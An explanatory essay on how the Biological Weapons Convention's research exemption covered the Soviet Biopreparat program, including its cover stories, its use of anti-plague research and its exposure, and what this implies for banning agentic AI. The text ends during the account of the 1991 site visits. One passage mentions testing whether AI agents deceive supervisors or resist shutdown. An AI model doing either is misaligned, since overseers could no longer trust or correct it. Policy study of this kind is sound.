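# Defensive-research exemptions as cover for prohibited weapons programs, and what they imply for a ban on agentic AI

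## Why weapons bans permit some research

A research exemption is a clause that permits work on a banned thing for a stated purpose, such as defence, safety or peaceful use. Treaties that ban a weapon usually contain one, because the materials and skills needed to make the weapon are also needed for medicine, industry and defence against it. The exemption also gives a government that wants the weapon a respectable reason to hire the right specialists and buy the right equipment. The Soviet Union exploited this when its Biopreparat organisation ran a weapons program under cover of civilian biology research. Proposals to ban agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction, face the same difficulty, because researchers who study the dangers of such systems need access to them.

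Biological weapons are the model case. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to possession. States began signing it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025).

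### The wording of Article I

Under Article I, members promise never to develop, make, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin unless both its type and its amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccination does. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, a 2021 introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov takes "prophylactic" and "protective" to cover vaccines, antidotes, treatments, protective clothing and filtration systems. Article I separately bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, with no protective exception.

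Arms control lawyers call this kind of rule a general purpose criterion because it bans materials by intended purpose rather than by a fixed list. Pearson (2004), in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*, treats it as a key element of the convention and warns of dangers to peace if members let it weaken. Both the type and the amount of a material must have a peaceful justification. A laboratory that keeps a small culture of the anthrax bacterium to test a vaccine meets both conditions. A plant that holds tonnes of the same bacterium fails on quantity, because no vaccine program needs that much. An agent with no peaceful use fails on type, in any amount. The hard cases involve small quantities, because the early work of a weapons program can look like that of a vaccine program.

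The drafters wrote the rule this way for practical reasons. According to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, they recognised that the items they wanted to ban also had legitimate uses. Vaccine makers often have to grow the pathogen they are targeting, and people who build detectors have to test them on the substance or organism to be detected. A flat ban on named pathogens would have stopped both kinds of work.

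A list would also have gone out of date. *The Prevention of CBW* (1971), a study that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published during the negotiations, argued in its discussion of tear-gas weapons that detailed descriptions become outdated as technology advances, while general ones last longer but politicians and lawyers can stretch their meaning. Toxins were also hard to classify. Hydrogen cyanide was used as a war gas in both world wars, industry uses it in bulk, and some four hundred varieties of plant produce it, so even whether it was a chemical or a biological product was open to argument. A test of purpose makes most of that argument unnecessary. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) finds that the 1972 wording still covers gene drives, AI-designed pathogens and the speculative organisms known as mirror biology, none of which anyone could have listed in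 1971.

The convention's final text restricts research less than the first draft did. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), a chronology of the negotiations, reproduces that draft, which Britain tabled in July 1969. It forbade members to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at producing the banned agents, and it did not include the word "protective" in its accepted purposes. The final Article I includes "protective" and omits research. It bans development, which the British draft had not mentioned, but it defines neither research nor development, so each government must judge where studying an agent becomes developing one. Tuzmukhamedov concludes that the convention does not ban research and development on defences, whether or not such work counts as peaceful.

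SIPRI pointed out that Britain intended to continue its own defensive research, which laboratories could not then do without producing some of the agents. The argument for allowing such research anyway is that a government that cannot be sure its rivals have disarmed will want masks and vaccines. SIPRI accepted that among hostile, advanced countries, a lack of defences might increase the temptation to cheat and attack.

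SIPRI's team thought that defensive work increases the mistrust that prompts it. Defensive researchers concentrate on the most dangerous new agents in order to find defenses against them, and work on those agents alarms outsiders. The team also rejected the common claim that no law can prohibit research. It argued that scientists hardly ever search for new weapons agents unless a government commissions them, so a ban on that search would not affect ordinary science. Ideally, the team would have abolished defensive preparations altogether. Failing that, it wanted them to be open and, as far as possible, international. The convention permits protective work and does not require states to let foreigners see it.

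### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members promise to consult one another, and any of them may complain to the UN Security Council. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiated a few years earlier, relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check on its members.

The lack of verification in the biological weapons ban was deliberate. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces it to the British view in 1968 that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man". Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, but living organisms reproduce, so counting them means little, and hospitals, universities and factories all have the equipment to grow them. In 1969, an official at Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office wrote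 to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that he preferred an unverified ban to no ban. He thought it much easier to investigate a charge against particular people at a particular place than to establish that nobody anywhere was breaking the rule.

Even the complaints procedure was weaker than Britain had proposed. Britain's draft would have sent complaints about the use of biological weapons to the UN Secretary-General for investigation. The United States and the Soviet Union had complaints go to the Security Council instead, where, as UNIDIR notes, each could veto an inquiry into itself or its allies. Later talks on a compliance protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. The American negotiator's reason, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), was that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons".

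Laboratories doing permitted research also suffer when legality depends on purpose and nobody has a mandate to inspect, because a false charge can be nearly as hard to resolve as a true one. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the Biological Weapons Convention through laboratories in Ukraine. It called a consultative meeting and then complained to the Security Council. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that the members at the meeting reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit.

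### Limits by purpose, quantity and place

Drafters can limit an exemption by purpose, but they can also set a maximum quantity or name the facilities and licence holders that may do the work.

Under a purpose limit, legality depends on why a laboratory does its work. Such a limit needs little updating, but outsiders have to infer motive from budgets, buildings, staff and publications, and the permitted purposes can be read broadly. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated over the failed protocol, considered a draft that defined protective purposes as those "directly linked with protection from biological weapons" and listed industry, agriculture, medicine and research among the other peaceful purposes. The text was in square brackets, which meant that the diplomats had not agreed on it. Even if they had, it would not have settled much, because it counted research itself as a peaceful purpose.

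A quantity limit requires measuring a stockpile rather than judging a motive. SIPRI recalled proposals by Britain and the United States in 1933, and by Yugoslavia in 1970, under which states would report the limited amounts of tear gas they produced for their police. Such a limit can work for chemicals, which do not multiply in storage, but it works poorly for bacteria, because a culture below any sensible limit can grow far beyond it. Article I refers to quantities but gives no figure, so the lawful amount is whatever the stated purpose can justify.

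The smallpox virus is restricted to named facilities. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* describes two centres, one in the United States and one in Russia, that the World Health Organization has designated to hold it. This arrangement is separate from the convention's own test in Article I, which depends on quantity and purpose. Finding the virus at a third site would be alarming regardless of either. However, a list of approved sites shows outsiders where to look but very little about what the staff are doing there. Someone also has to maintain the list and decide who belongs on it.

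These limits can reinforce one another. For tear gas, SIPRI suggested allowing only small hand-thrown grenades and other short-range devices suited to riots, forbidding bombs and shells, and capping quantities. A state that wanted to cheat would then have to get around several rules, each checked with a different kind of evidence.

### How states abuse an exemption

Diversion is the use of permitted people, equipment or results for a prohibited purpose. It takes place inside a facility that the exemption covers. For example, a vaccine institute might do genuine public health work on one floor and weapons work on another, with the same staff and purchase orders. Other governments know where the facility is, but they can learn about particular rooms and projects only through access, records and interviews.

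A state can also do the forbidden work at a secret site that has no lawful program, and use the exemption for its cover story. The site's managers can tell outsiders, or their own staff, that a guarded complex of fermenters makes pesticides or animal vaccines. The story is plausible because the treaty allows others to make these products in similar buildings. Inspections confined to declared laboratories would find nothing wrong. Exposing the site depends on a defector, on intelligence, or on a right to visit places that the state never declared.

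In the most awkward form of abuse, a state builds latent capability through research that is lawful at every step. Latent capability is the ability to produce a banned thing quickly without yet possessing it. Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break a ban and its possession of the banned capability, and it should be compared with the time other members need to notice the decision and respond. Lawful research is tolerable if breakout takes five years and a response takes one, but if breakout takes a month, the ban may protect nobody. An inspector who visited every laboratory could still truthfully report full compliance.

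Ordinary industry gives a country some latent weapons capability, whatever a treaty's exemption permits. In its overview of the convention, NTI lists among the obstacles to verification that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. SIPRI observed in 1971 that the laboratories and specialists of a weapons program could switch readily to peaceful microbiology. Presumably many of them could also switch back. A research exemption can add more specific capability, such as a team that has already handled the dangerous agents and knows which ideas failed. In the extreme case, the permitted object and the forbidden one are the same, as with peaceful nuclear explosions, for which the United Nations General Assembly once proposed an international service.

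A state does not have to keep such a capability just because a treaty permits it. After the convention entered into force, Britain moved its Microbiological Research Establishment from the defence ministry to the public health service and kept about twelve scientists to watch for biological threats. According to Pearson, they spent much of their time working out how to decontaminate Gruinard Island, where Britain had tested anthrax during the Second World War. The Soviet Union was bound by the same Article I but, by UNIDIR's account, was in breach of the convention from 1975 to 1991. The exemption limited what both governments could do openly, but it did not determine their aims.

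### The same question for AI

An agentic AI system, given a goal, might plan the steps, write and run software, check the results and continue for hours without a person approving each action. Tool AI only answers questions or does narrow tasks under human direction, such as marking possible tumours on a scan. The boundary between them depends partly on use, as it does with a pathogen, because a developer can often turn a model that answers questions into an agent by connecting it to other software and letting it act repeatedly.

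Drafters of a ban on autonomous AI would therefore face the same problem as the drafters of Article I, because safety researchers would want to study the systems it forbids. To learn whether an agent deceives its supervisors, or whether a shutdown mechanism still works on a system that plans ahead, they need an agent to test, much as the builder of an anthrax detector needs anthrax. A ban with no exemption would stop that work and leave governments knowing less about systems that a rival might be building in secret. But a generous exemption would let national laboratories lawfully keep working agents, the computers that run them and the people who understand them, and the breakout time might then be very short. At least one draft AI agreement is meant to avoid both outcomes by allowing some restricted research under monitoring.

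## How Biopreparat hid a weapons program behind civilian and defensive biology

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it already had a germ warfare program, and its leaders were replacing that program with a much larger one based on genetic engineering. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat. Most people who had heard of Biopreparat thought it was a branch of the pharmaceutical and microbiological industry.

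Biopreparat's main cover was ordinary civilian industry. Officials reserved the claim that its work was defensive for people who had seen too much to believe the civilian story. Biopreparat is therefore only partly an example of a state exploiting a treaty's allowance for defensive research, though it is often cited as one.

### The evidence and its gaps

Russia's defence ministry has never opened its records on the program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the officers and officials who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. Most of the evidence comes from former Biopreparat staff who defected, or who stayed in Russia and talked later. They knew their own institutes well, but even the managers among them lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top.

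The fullest history is a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists over roughly a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They could not establish whom the weapons were meant for. One theory they explore is that the weapons were for sabotage or terrorism, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

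Two Biopreparat insiders wrote memoirs. Ken Alibek, an army doctor, was its first deputy chief from 1988 until 1992 and then moved to the United States, where he published *Biohazard* (1999) with Stephen Handelman. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) contains notes from a talk where Leitenberg said, more or less, that "some of Alibek is right, some is not", and rejected Alibek's story of germ warheads on long-range missiles. Alibek is probably a better witness to his own recruitment and cover identity than to strategic plans. Igor Domaradskij directed two anti-plague institutes before he joined Biopreparat, so he had worked on both the defensive and the offensive side. *Return to Obolensk* describes how he and a co-author came to rewrite his memoir in English.

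*The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021, Introduction), a history of Biopreparat, draws on memoirs as well as documents in the Russian archives, business correspondence, and interviews with British companies that dealt with the organisation. These other sources offer some check on what former staff remember, though they cannot replace the defence ministry's files.

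### The decision of 1969–1971

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, often with offensive and defensive research in the same institutes. By the late 1960s the program was stagnating. Domaradskij recalled that the military command considered closing it because it produced so little, and many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak. Until 1964 the party backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

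Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to close that gap. He was a chemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled the memorandum on a 1938 letter to Stalin proposing a nuclear weapons program. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy. Lecture slides on the Leitenberg and Zilinskas book from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, list three more scientists behind the memorandum, including Viktor Zhdanov, known for his part in eradicating smallpox. According to *Return to Obolensk*,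 Zhdanov also headed the weapons program's interagency council.

Ovchinnikov seems to have cared more about biology than about weapons. Former colleagues credited him with saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the line may be apocryphal, but several scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that weapons research did not interest Ovchinnikov personally. Leitenberg told his audience that biologists pushed for the program as a quick way to rebuild Soviet genetics. If so, some of the program's founders wanted the civilian science for its own sake and used the weapons to pay for it, which must have made the civilian cover story easier to tell.

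Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, because Brezhnev's Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the defence ministry. He found one in General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the army's medical service during the Second World War and served as Stalin's health minister. Smirnov had headed the General Staff's biological warfare directorate since the 1950s, and Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". Smirnov could now argue to sceptical colleagues that American scientists had a new technology and that the Pentagon would use it. To run the enlarged program, the General Staff replaced his directorate with a new one, the 15th, which he led until 1985.

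Much of this account is reconstructed, because no outsider has seen a record of the General Staff's discussions. Zilinskas infers the General Staff's reasoning partly from what former officers have said about nuclear and conventional arms. The dates are also uncertain. He places the decision between 1969 and 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. In Alibek and Handelman's account, Ovchinnikov approached the defence ministry in 1972 and Brezhnev issued a secret decree in 1973, after the signing. The two accounts agree on who made the case, and in both the program was growing when the treaty took effect in 1975.

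The Soviet government first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but it changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the treaty's final text with the United States. According to the CISSM slides, the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for verification. The United States also wanted these deletions, and very few Soviet officials knew about the weapons program, so the deletions don't show that Soviet diplomats were trying to protect a program their generals had just approved.

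### Soviet distrust and American disinformation

President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive program on 25 November 1969. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions, with American and foreign reporters watching. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the army had left them, but seeing idle laboratories there could not prove that the work had stopped everywhere.

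The Soviets believed that the United States had closed its military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet government was itself doing something similar through Biopreparat. According to Wellerstein's summary of Leitenberg's talk, Soviet leaders were convinced that the Americans were cheating because they themselves would have cheated in the same position.

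The suspicion also had some basis in earlier events. In August 1967 a top secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of a large American program and called for matching preparations. The United States did have a program at that time. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, often sent the General Staff inflated estimates of American strength, which helped the generals win funds. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the GRU and the KGB must have known from raw intelligence that the Americans had stopped, and that they need not have told anyone below them, though nobody has documented this. The CISSM slides also list the simpler motive of gaining an advantage by cheating once the United States had disarmed.

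American intelligence may have made the distrust worse. From the mid-1960s, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about chemical weapons and later about biological ones. After Nixon's announcement, they added the claim that the United States had kept a secret offensive program. After the FBI briefed a group at the State Department in mid-1971, one participant saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council. The operation ended that year. It is unclear what, if anything, the Americans then told the Soviets, and Wellerstein doubts anyone would have believed a retraction.

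Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a belief that Soviet officials already held, according to FAS. They have found no direct evidence that it did. The CISSM slides report that the false information does not appear in the available Politburo documents or in any version of the scientists' memorandum or the Central Committee's decision, and that no informant had heard of it. This is only weak evidence that the operation had no effect, because the important files are closed and the informants had no access to intelligence at that level. The last false reports went out while the decision was being made, so they could have influenced it. But Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics and Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and both had these reasons regardless of what the double agent reported. The operation could have made their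 case more persuasive, but it probably did not create the program.

### Two edicts and a civilian agency

According to Zilinskas, the government issued two edicts. A top-secret edict in 1971 gave high priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, covered civilian biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

The civilian edict had a real purpose, because Soviet medicine and farming needed the technology too, but it also helped hide the secret program. New institutes, large equipment orders and a recruiting drive for microbiologists would have been hard to conceal. After 1974 they no longer had to be, because anyone who noticed them could attribute them to the national effort to catch up in biotechnology.

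On paper, Biopreparat belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, the government's administration for the microbiological industry, but its weapons tasks came from the defence ministry's 15th Directorate, which used a post office box number as its name. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet arms production, oversaw the work. A general in the state planning committee managed the budget so that the civilian officials who handled the rest of the economy never saw it.

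The army officers at Biopreparat passed as civilians. Alibek was a colonel, but he did not wear his uniform there, and he carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed. One showed his military rank, and the other described him as a civilian employee. When he arrived in uniform for his first posting in 1975, at a plant near Omutninsk, his commanding officer reprimanded him.

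Biopreparat was only part of the program. The defence ministry kept its own institutes in Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and outsiders know much less about them. The agriculture ministry had a separate program, code-named Ekology, against crops and livestock. Biopreparat's share, code-named Ferment, was directed against people, and institutes of the health ministry and the Academy of Sciences contributed research to it.

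Estimates of Biopreparat's size vary, partly because the sources count different things. Rimmington gives it 30,000 to 40,000 staff, five major research institutes with a military focus, five dual-use production plants, and numerous design and pilot facilities. Alibek and Handelman put Biopreparat at about 30,000 employees in the late 1980s and the whole Soviet program at more than 60,000. FAS's *Biopreparat* counts about forty research and production facilities, about a dozen of them major complexes. The CISSM slides name five principal weapons sites and add forty others, including plants kept in reserve for wartime production.

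These figures do not show how many people knew they were building weapons. Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 employees, and according to the same slides, thirty of them held the clearance given to those who knew its purpose.

### Who heard which story

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and each Biopreparat institute had more than one. Which one a person heard depended on how much they already knew and what their work required.

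| Audience | What officials told them about an institute |
|---|---|
| Local residents and casual outsiders | It does civilian research or makes civilian products |
| People who knew that it handled dangerous microbes, including staff with lower clearance | It does secret research on defence against biological weapons |
| Holders of "F clearance" | It develops biological weapons |

Biopreparat needed some real civilian work to make its cover story believable. The CISSM slides estimate that about 15 percent of an institute's work was civilian, and describe that work as cover. Officially, Omutninsk made pesticides and other farm chemicals. It had schools and dormitories, trucks came and went all day, and the guards at the front gate wore ordinary clothes.

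FAS, by contrast, describes Biopreparat's staff as split roughly evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. The two figures may not conflict, because research on an antidote could count as civilian medicine, as defence against an enemy's weapons, or as protection for the Soviet Union's own troops. The 15 percent also describes work at the institutes, while Biopreparat as a whole made a large share of the country's biotechnology products. Without Biopreparat's internal accounts, nobody can say how much of its effort was civilian, defensive or neither.

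A pesticide factory has no obvious need for dangerous human pathogens or for laboratories closed to regional officials, but a claim of defensive research could explain both. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, cites a former Biopreparat scientist on how an institute handled a curious local official. The institute told the official that its research was defensive and therefore secret. If an outsider discovered that it was working with a particular virus, the institute would say it was developing a vaccine.

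Recruits also heard that the work was defensive. In April 1975 an interviewer told Alibek, then finishing his training as a military doctor, that the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek assumed this was not the whole truth, but he was twenty-five and flattered to be asked. At Omutninsk, KGB officers asked new arrivals to sign forms describing top secret research "for defensive purposes".

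Then a KGB officer met each of them alone. He told Alibek that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty prohibiting biological weapons, but added, "we believe that the Americans are lying". The talk lasted five minutes. Alibek writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

According to the CISSM slides, scientists at the defence ministry's institutes knew about the treaty and heard that the Americans were breaking it, while Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it. Alibek was an army officer posted to Biopreparat, which may be why his experience resembles that of scientists at the military institutes. Civilian scientists could not easily have looked up the rules. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had taken effect, but it did not print Article I, which contains the prohibition and its exceptions, or Article II, which required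 members to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. But former weapons scientists have an obvious reason to say that they did not know their work was illegal.

The KGB continued its briefings. All the scientists from secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended sessions where officers told them the United States was doing offensive research, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. The officers never presented evidence, and some of the scientists found the sessions a crude appeal to patriotism.

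These briefings used "defence" in a sense that the treaty does not recognise. Article I does not permit a country to build weapons because it thinks a rival has them. A scientist could sincerely believe he was defending the Soviet Union while doing work that the exemption would not cover under any reading.

Accounts differ on how many people the cover stories fooled. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians on Ferment and Ekology did not know about the overall programs, and so did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Domaradskij scoffed at this and said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Alibek's account supports both views. Within months of arriving, he and the other young officers were arguing about whether it was right to turn diseases into weapons. The production workers in the same compound knew nothing of this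 and thought the young officers were university graduates who had never done manual work. Whether people believed the cover stories presumably depended on their jobs. Someone who ran a pesticide line had no reason to doubt the civilian story, but a scientist who worked on pathogens every day would have found even the defensive one hard to believe for long.

The clearance system also kept senior officials ignorant of the biological program. It was classified above the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal, and between 1969 and 1971 very few civilian officials or officers had access to it. According to the CISSM slides, only four people knew everything about it in Mikhail Gorbachev's time: Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defence industry.

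### The defence program behind the defence story

The defensive story was plausible because the Soviet Union did have a large program to protect itself against biological weapons. It was code-named Problem 5, after the fifth in a series of commissions that the health ministry had set up to deal with plague, cholera and other dangerous diseases. The defence ministry decided what Problem 5 should study and sent orders to the health ministry. The commission, at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, then divided the tasks among laboratories. Many of the tasks went to the anti-plague system, a network of institutes and field stations that tracked dangerous infections across the country.

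Zilinskas's sources disagree about when the commission began, but anti-plague institutes were doing this kind of work by the 1960s, well before the treaty, so it was not invented to take advantage of Article I. The work grew considerably in the mid-1970s, which Zilinskas attributes to officials' fear that foreign visitors to the 1980 Moscow Olympics would bring in exotic diseases. The anti-plague system also had mobile teams trained to investigate suspected biological attacks. In Georgia, these teams helped contain cholera outbreaks in the 1970s.

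The offensive program used this work in two ways. First, it served as a cover story, so Biopreparat's staff knew about Problem 5. Problem 5's own scientists, with the possible exception of a few institute directors, knew nothing of Ferment, and many did not even know about Problem 5. An institute director might spend hours translating a coded order into terms his scientists could work from without learning whom it was for, and hours more putting their results back into code.

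The anti-plague system also supplied the weapons program with strains and research. Its scientists collected microbes on field expeditions and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the defence ministry. Analysts at the defence ministry monitored all research at anti-plague facilities and asked the health ministry for any material they wanted, so the weapons laboratories did not have to repeat basic studies that defensive scientists had already done. Most of the people whose work was diverted did not know about it. In one case, KGB officers broke into a scientist's office safe at the anti-plague institute in Rostov and stole his handwritten research notes.

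The anti-plague institute in Volgograd worked for both programs. A government decree in 1971 made it a dedicated Problem 5 facility. From 1983 to 1990 it also worked closely with two Biopreparat institutes, supplying microbes and methods that they used to develop weapons. In 1987 the Soviet Union sent the United Nations a list of its biological defence facilities under a new reporting agreement among treaty members. The list named ten health ministry facilities, including the Volgograd institute. The entry was accurate, because the institute did defensive research, but it also gave an official defensive label to a place that was helping to develop weapons.

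Before 1987 the Soviet government made little use of the exemption abroad and told its story about defence mainly to Soviet citizens. The treaty permitted defensive research, so the government could have described at least some of it publicly, but Soviet journals published almost nothing labelled as defensive. When the government ratified the treaty in 1975, it announced that it had never had an offensive program and had no stockpiles to destroy, but it did not mention any defensive work that might explain suspicious laboratories.

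The claim that the program was defensive was originally meant for inquisitive local officials. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, but under Vladimir Putin, Russia's official position has been that all the work was defensive and therefore legal. The current director of the institute that Ovchinnikov once led has praised him for convincing the country's leaders to take "biosecurity" seriously.

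### What the exemption contributed

Biopreparat used the two halves of Article I's phrase "protective or other peaceful purposes" differently. The allowance for other peaceful purposes, such as medicine and industry, covered its production plants, most of its visible buildings and probably its foreign purchases. When Alibek arrived in 1976 at a plant in the Siberian town of Berdsk, he found hundreds of unopened boxes of laboratory equipment, including American and Japanese fermenters and French flasks. Most of the equipment came from the United States and Britain, and it was standard machinery with many civilian uses. A Western company could sell it to a Soviet maker of medicines without much thought, but would probably have hesitated if the customer had described itself as a secret military defence laboratory.

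The allowance for protective work mattered most inside the institutes. It gave them a reason to have dangerous microbes and closed laboratories that civilian work could not justify. The real defence program supplied some of those microbes, as well as research results. Talk of defence also made recruitment easier, because a young doctor could join without admitting at first that he would be making weapons.

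Still, the program could have existed without the exemption. The Soviet Union had combined offensive and defensive work in the same institutes for decades before any treaty prohibited the weapons. It also had specialists, test sites and a military directorate that wanted to survive. The treaty changed the penalty for discovery, and the government responded by adding secrecy. It gave institutes post office box numbers instead of addresses. Two KGB departments in each institute controlled documents and all communications, and the program was compartmentalized so that colleagues wouldn't learn about each other's work. No inspector had the power to demand access to the institutes or their records.

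The secrecy and the exemption did support each other in one respect. Because the treaty allowed states to keep protective research secret, a Soviet official who was told that work was "defensive and therefore secret" had no reason to find the answer odd. If the treaty had required defensive work to be open, as SIPRI wanted, a closed defence laboratory would itself have been suspicious, and Biopreparat would have needed another way to explain its pathogens. But openness about defence would not have exposed a site like Omutninsk, whose cover story was that it made pesticides.

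## How the Soviet program was exposed, and what site visits could not prove

The Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for more than fourteen years when a senior insider first described the program in detail to a Western government. Russia's president admitted the violation in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect. American and British intelligence agencies had suspected it much earlier, and an accident at a military laboratory killed more than sixty people in 1979, but the Soviet government could still deny everything. Defectors made the denials much harder to believe, and the foreign teams that later toured Soviet institutes spent much of their effort checking what defectors had said.

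### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1979 a military microbiology facility in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released a small quantity of dry anthrax spores into the air. At least 77 people fell ill and between 66 and 68 of them died, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat from the city's markets and close contact with sick animals.

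Anthrax is a disease of livestock, so the explanation could have been true. The test was how the victims had caught the disease, which their symptoms would indicate. Eating infected meat causes anthrax of the gut, handling sick animals causes sores on the skin, and breathing in spores causes anthrax in the lungs. Western analysts who followed reports from the Soviet Union suspected that the victims had anthrax in the lungs, but they could not examine the patients or the hospital records.

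American diplomats protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to the CISSM slides. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. Between 1986 and 1988 a senior Soviet health official, Pyotr Burgasov, defended the official story to treaty members in Geneva and then in the United States.

Even a proven leak would not have proved a violation. Article I lets a military laboratory keep some anthrax for work on vaccines, so the Soviet government could have admitted the accident and called the laboratory defensive. Instead it denied the leak, and the dispute remained about the medical facts until 1992, when Russian officials let a team led by Matthew Meselson visit the city, study the data and interview survivors. The team concluded that the spores had come from the military facility, and most experts now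 accept this.

An outbreak is useful evidence only if outsiders hear of it. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, reportedly after a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and NTI finds no sign that Western intelligence agencies knew about it at the time.

### What the intelligence agencies knew

The American and British agencies had a good idea of where to look. They suspected the Sverdlovsk compound and sites at Zagorsk, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, where the cover story was pesticides. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reported that the US government had told Congress every year from 1984 that the Soviet Union had an offensive program.

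The accusation was correct, but the US government had also made a doubtful one. In the "yellow rain" charge, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of making weapons from fungal toxins. According to the CISSM slides, the Soviet program produced no such toxins. Anyone outside the intelligence agencies would have had trouble telling which accusation was sound.

The agencies also had trouble judging the size of the program. A satellite photograph can show a guarded compound, but not what the staff are growing inside or why. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly describes an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence by the mid-1980s that still failed to move top policy makers. Kelly headed microbiology at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, and took part in every visit that followed. His account is one side's view, and outsiders have little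 to check it against because the teams' own reports are still classified.

### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik ran the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's main weapons institutes. He defected to Britain in October 1989, according to the CISSM slides; Kelly says only "late 1989". Pasechnik could explain what the work was for, which photographs could not show. His account showed both governments that they had underestimated the violation.

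On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain confronted the Soviet government in private, partly because they feared a public dispute would weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was losing control of the country. The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat wrote the Soviet reply, and Ken Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told Alibek he knew "that none of what is written here is true".

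Gorbachev first told the Americans and the British that he did not know and would find out. He later told them that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. But that same May, Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, had sent him a three-page memorandum describing the program. The memorandum included some false information and the familiar claim that the Americans were doing the same.

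By then the Soviet leadership had been preparing for inspectors for several years. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed biological weapons because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable of about eighteen months for destroying the stockpiles and the weapon-filling lines. The defence ministry and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and the filling machines were removed and the stockpile destroyed between 1989 and 1991. Advanced research continued. The prospect of inspection therefore helped get weapons destroyed, but this also removed the evidence that would have been hardest to explain, since a machine for filling bomblets has no medical use.

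### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat in 1990. The two sides then negotiated over the length of each visit, the size of the team, recording, vaccinations and which buildings counted as part of a site. They also agreed in advance on which institutes the experts would visit. Kelly complains that this gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

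In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. Kelly describes no particular dispute at the immunology institute in Chekhov, but there were serious ones at the other three.

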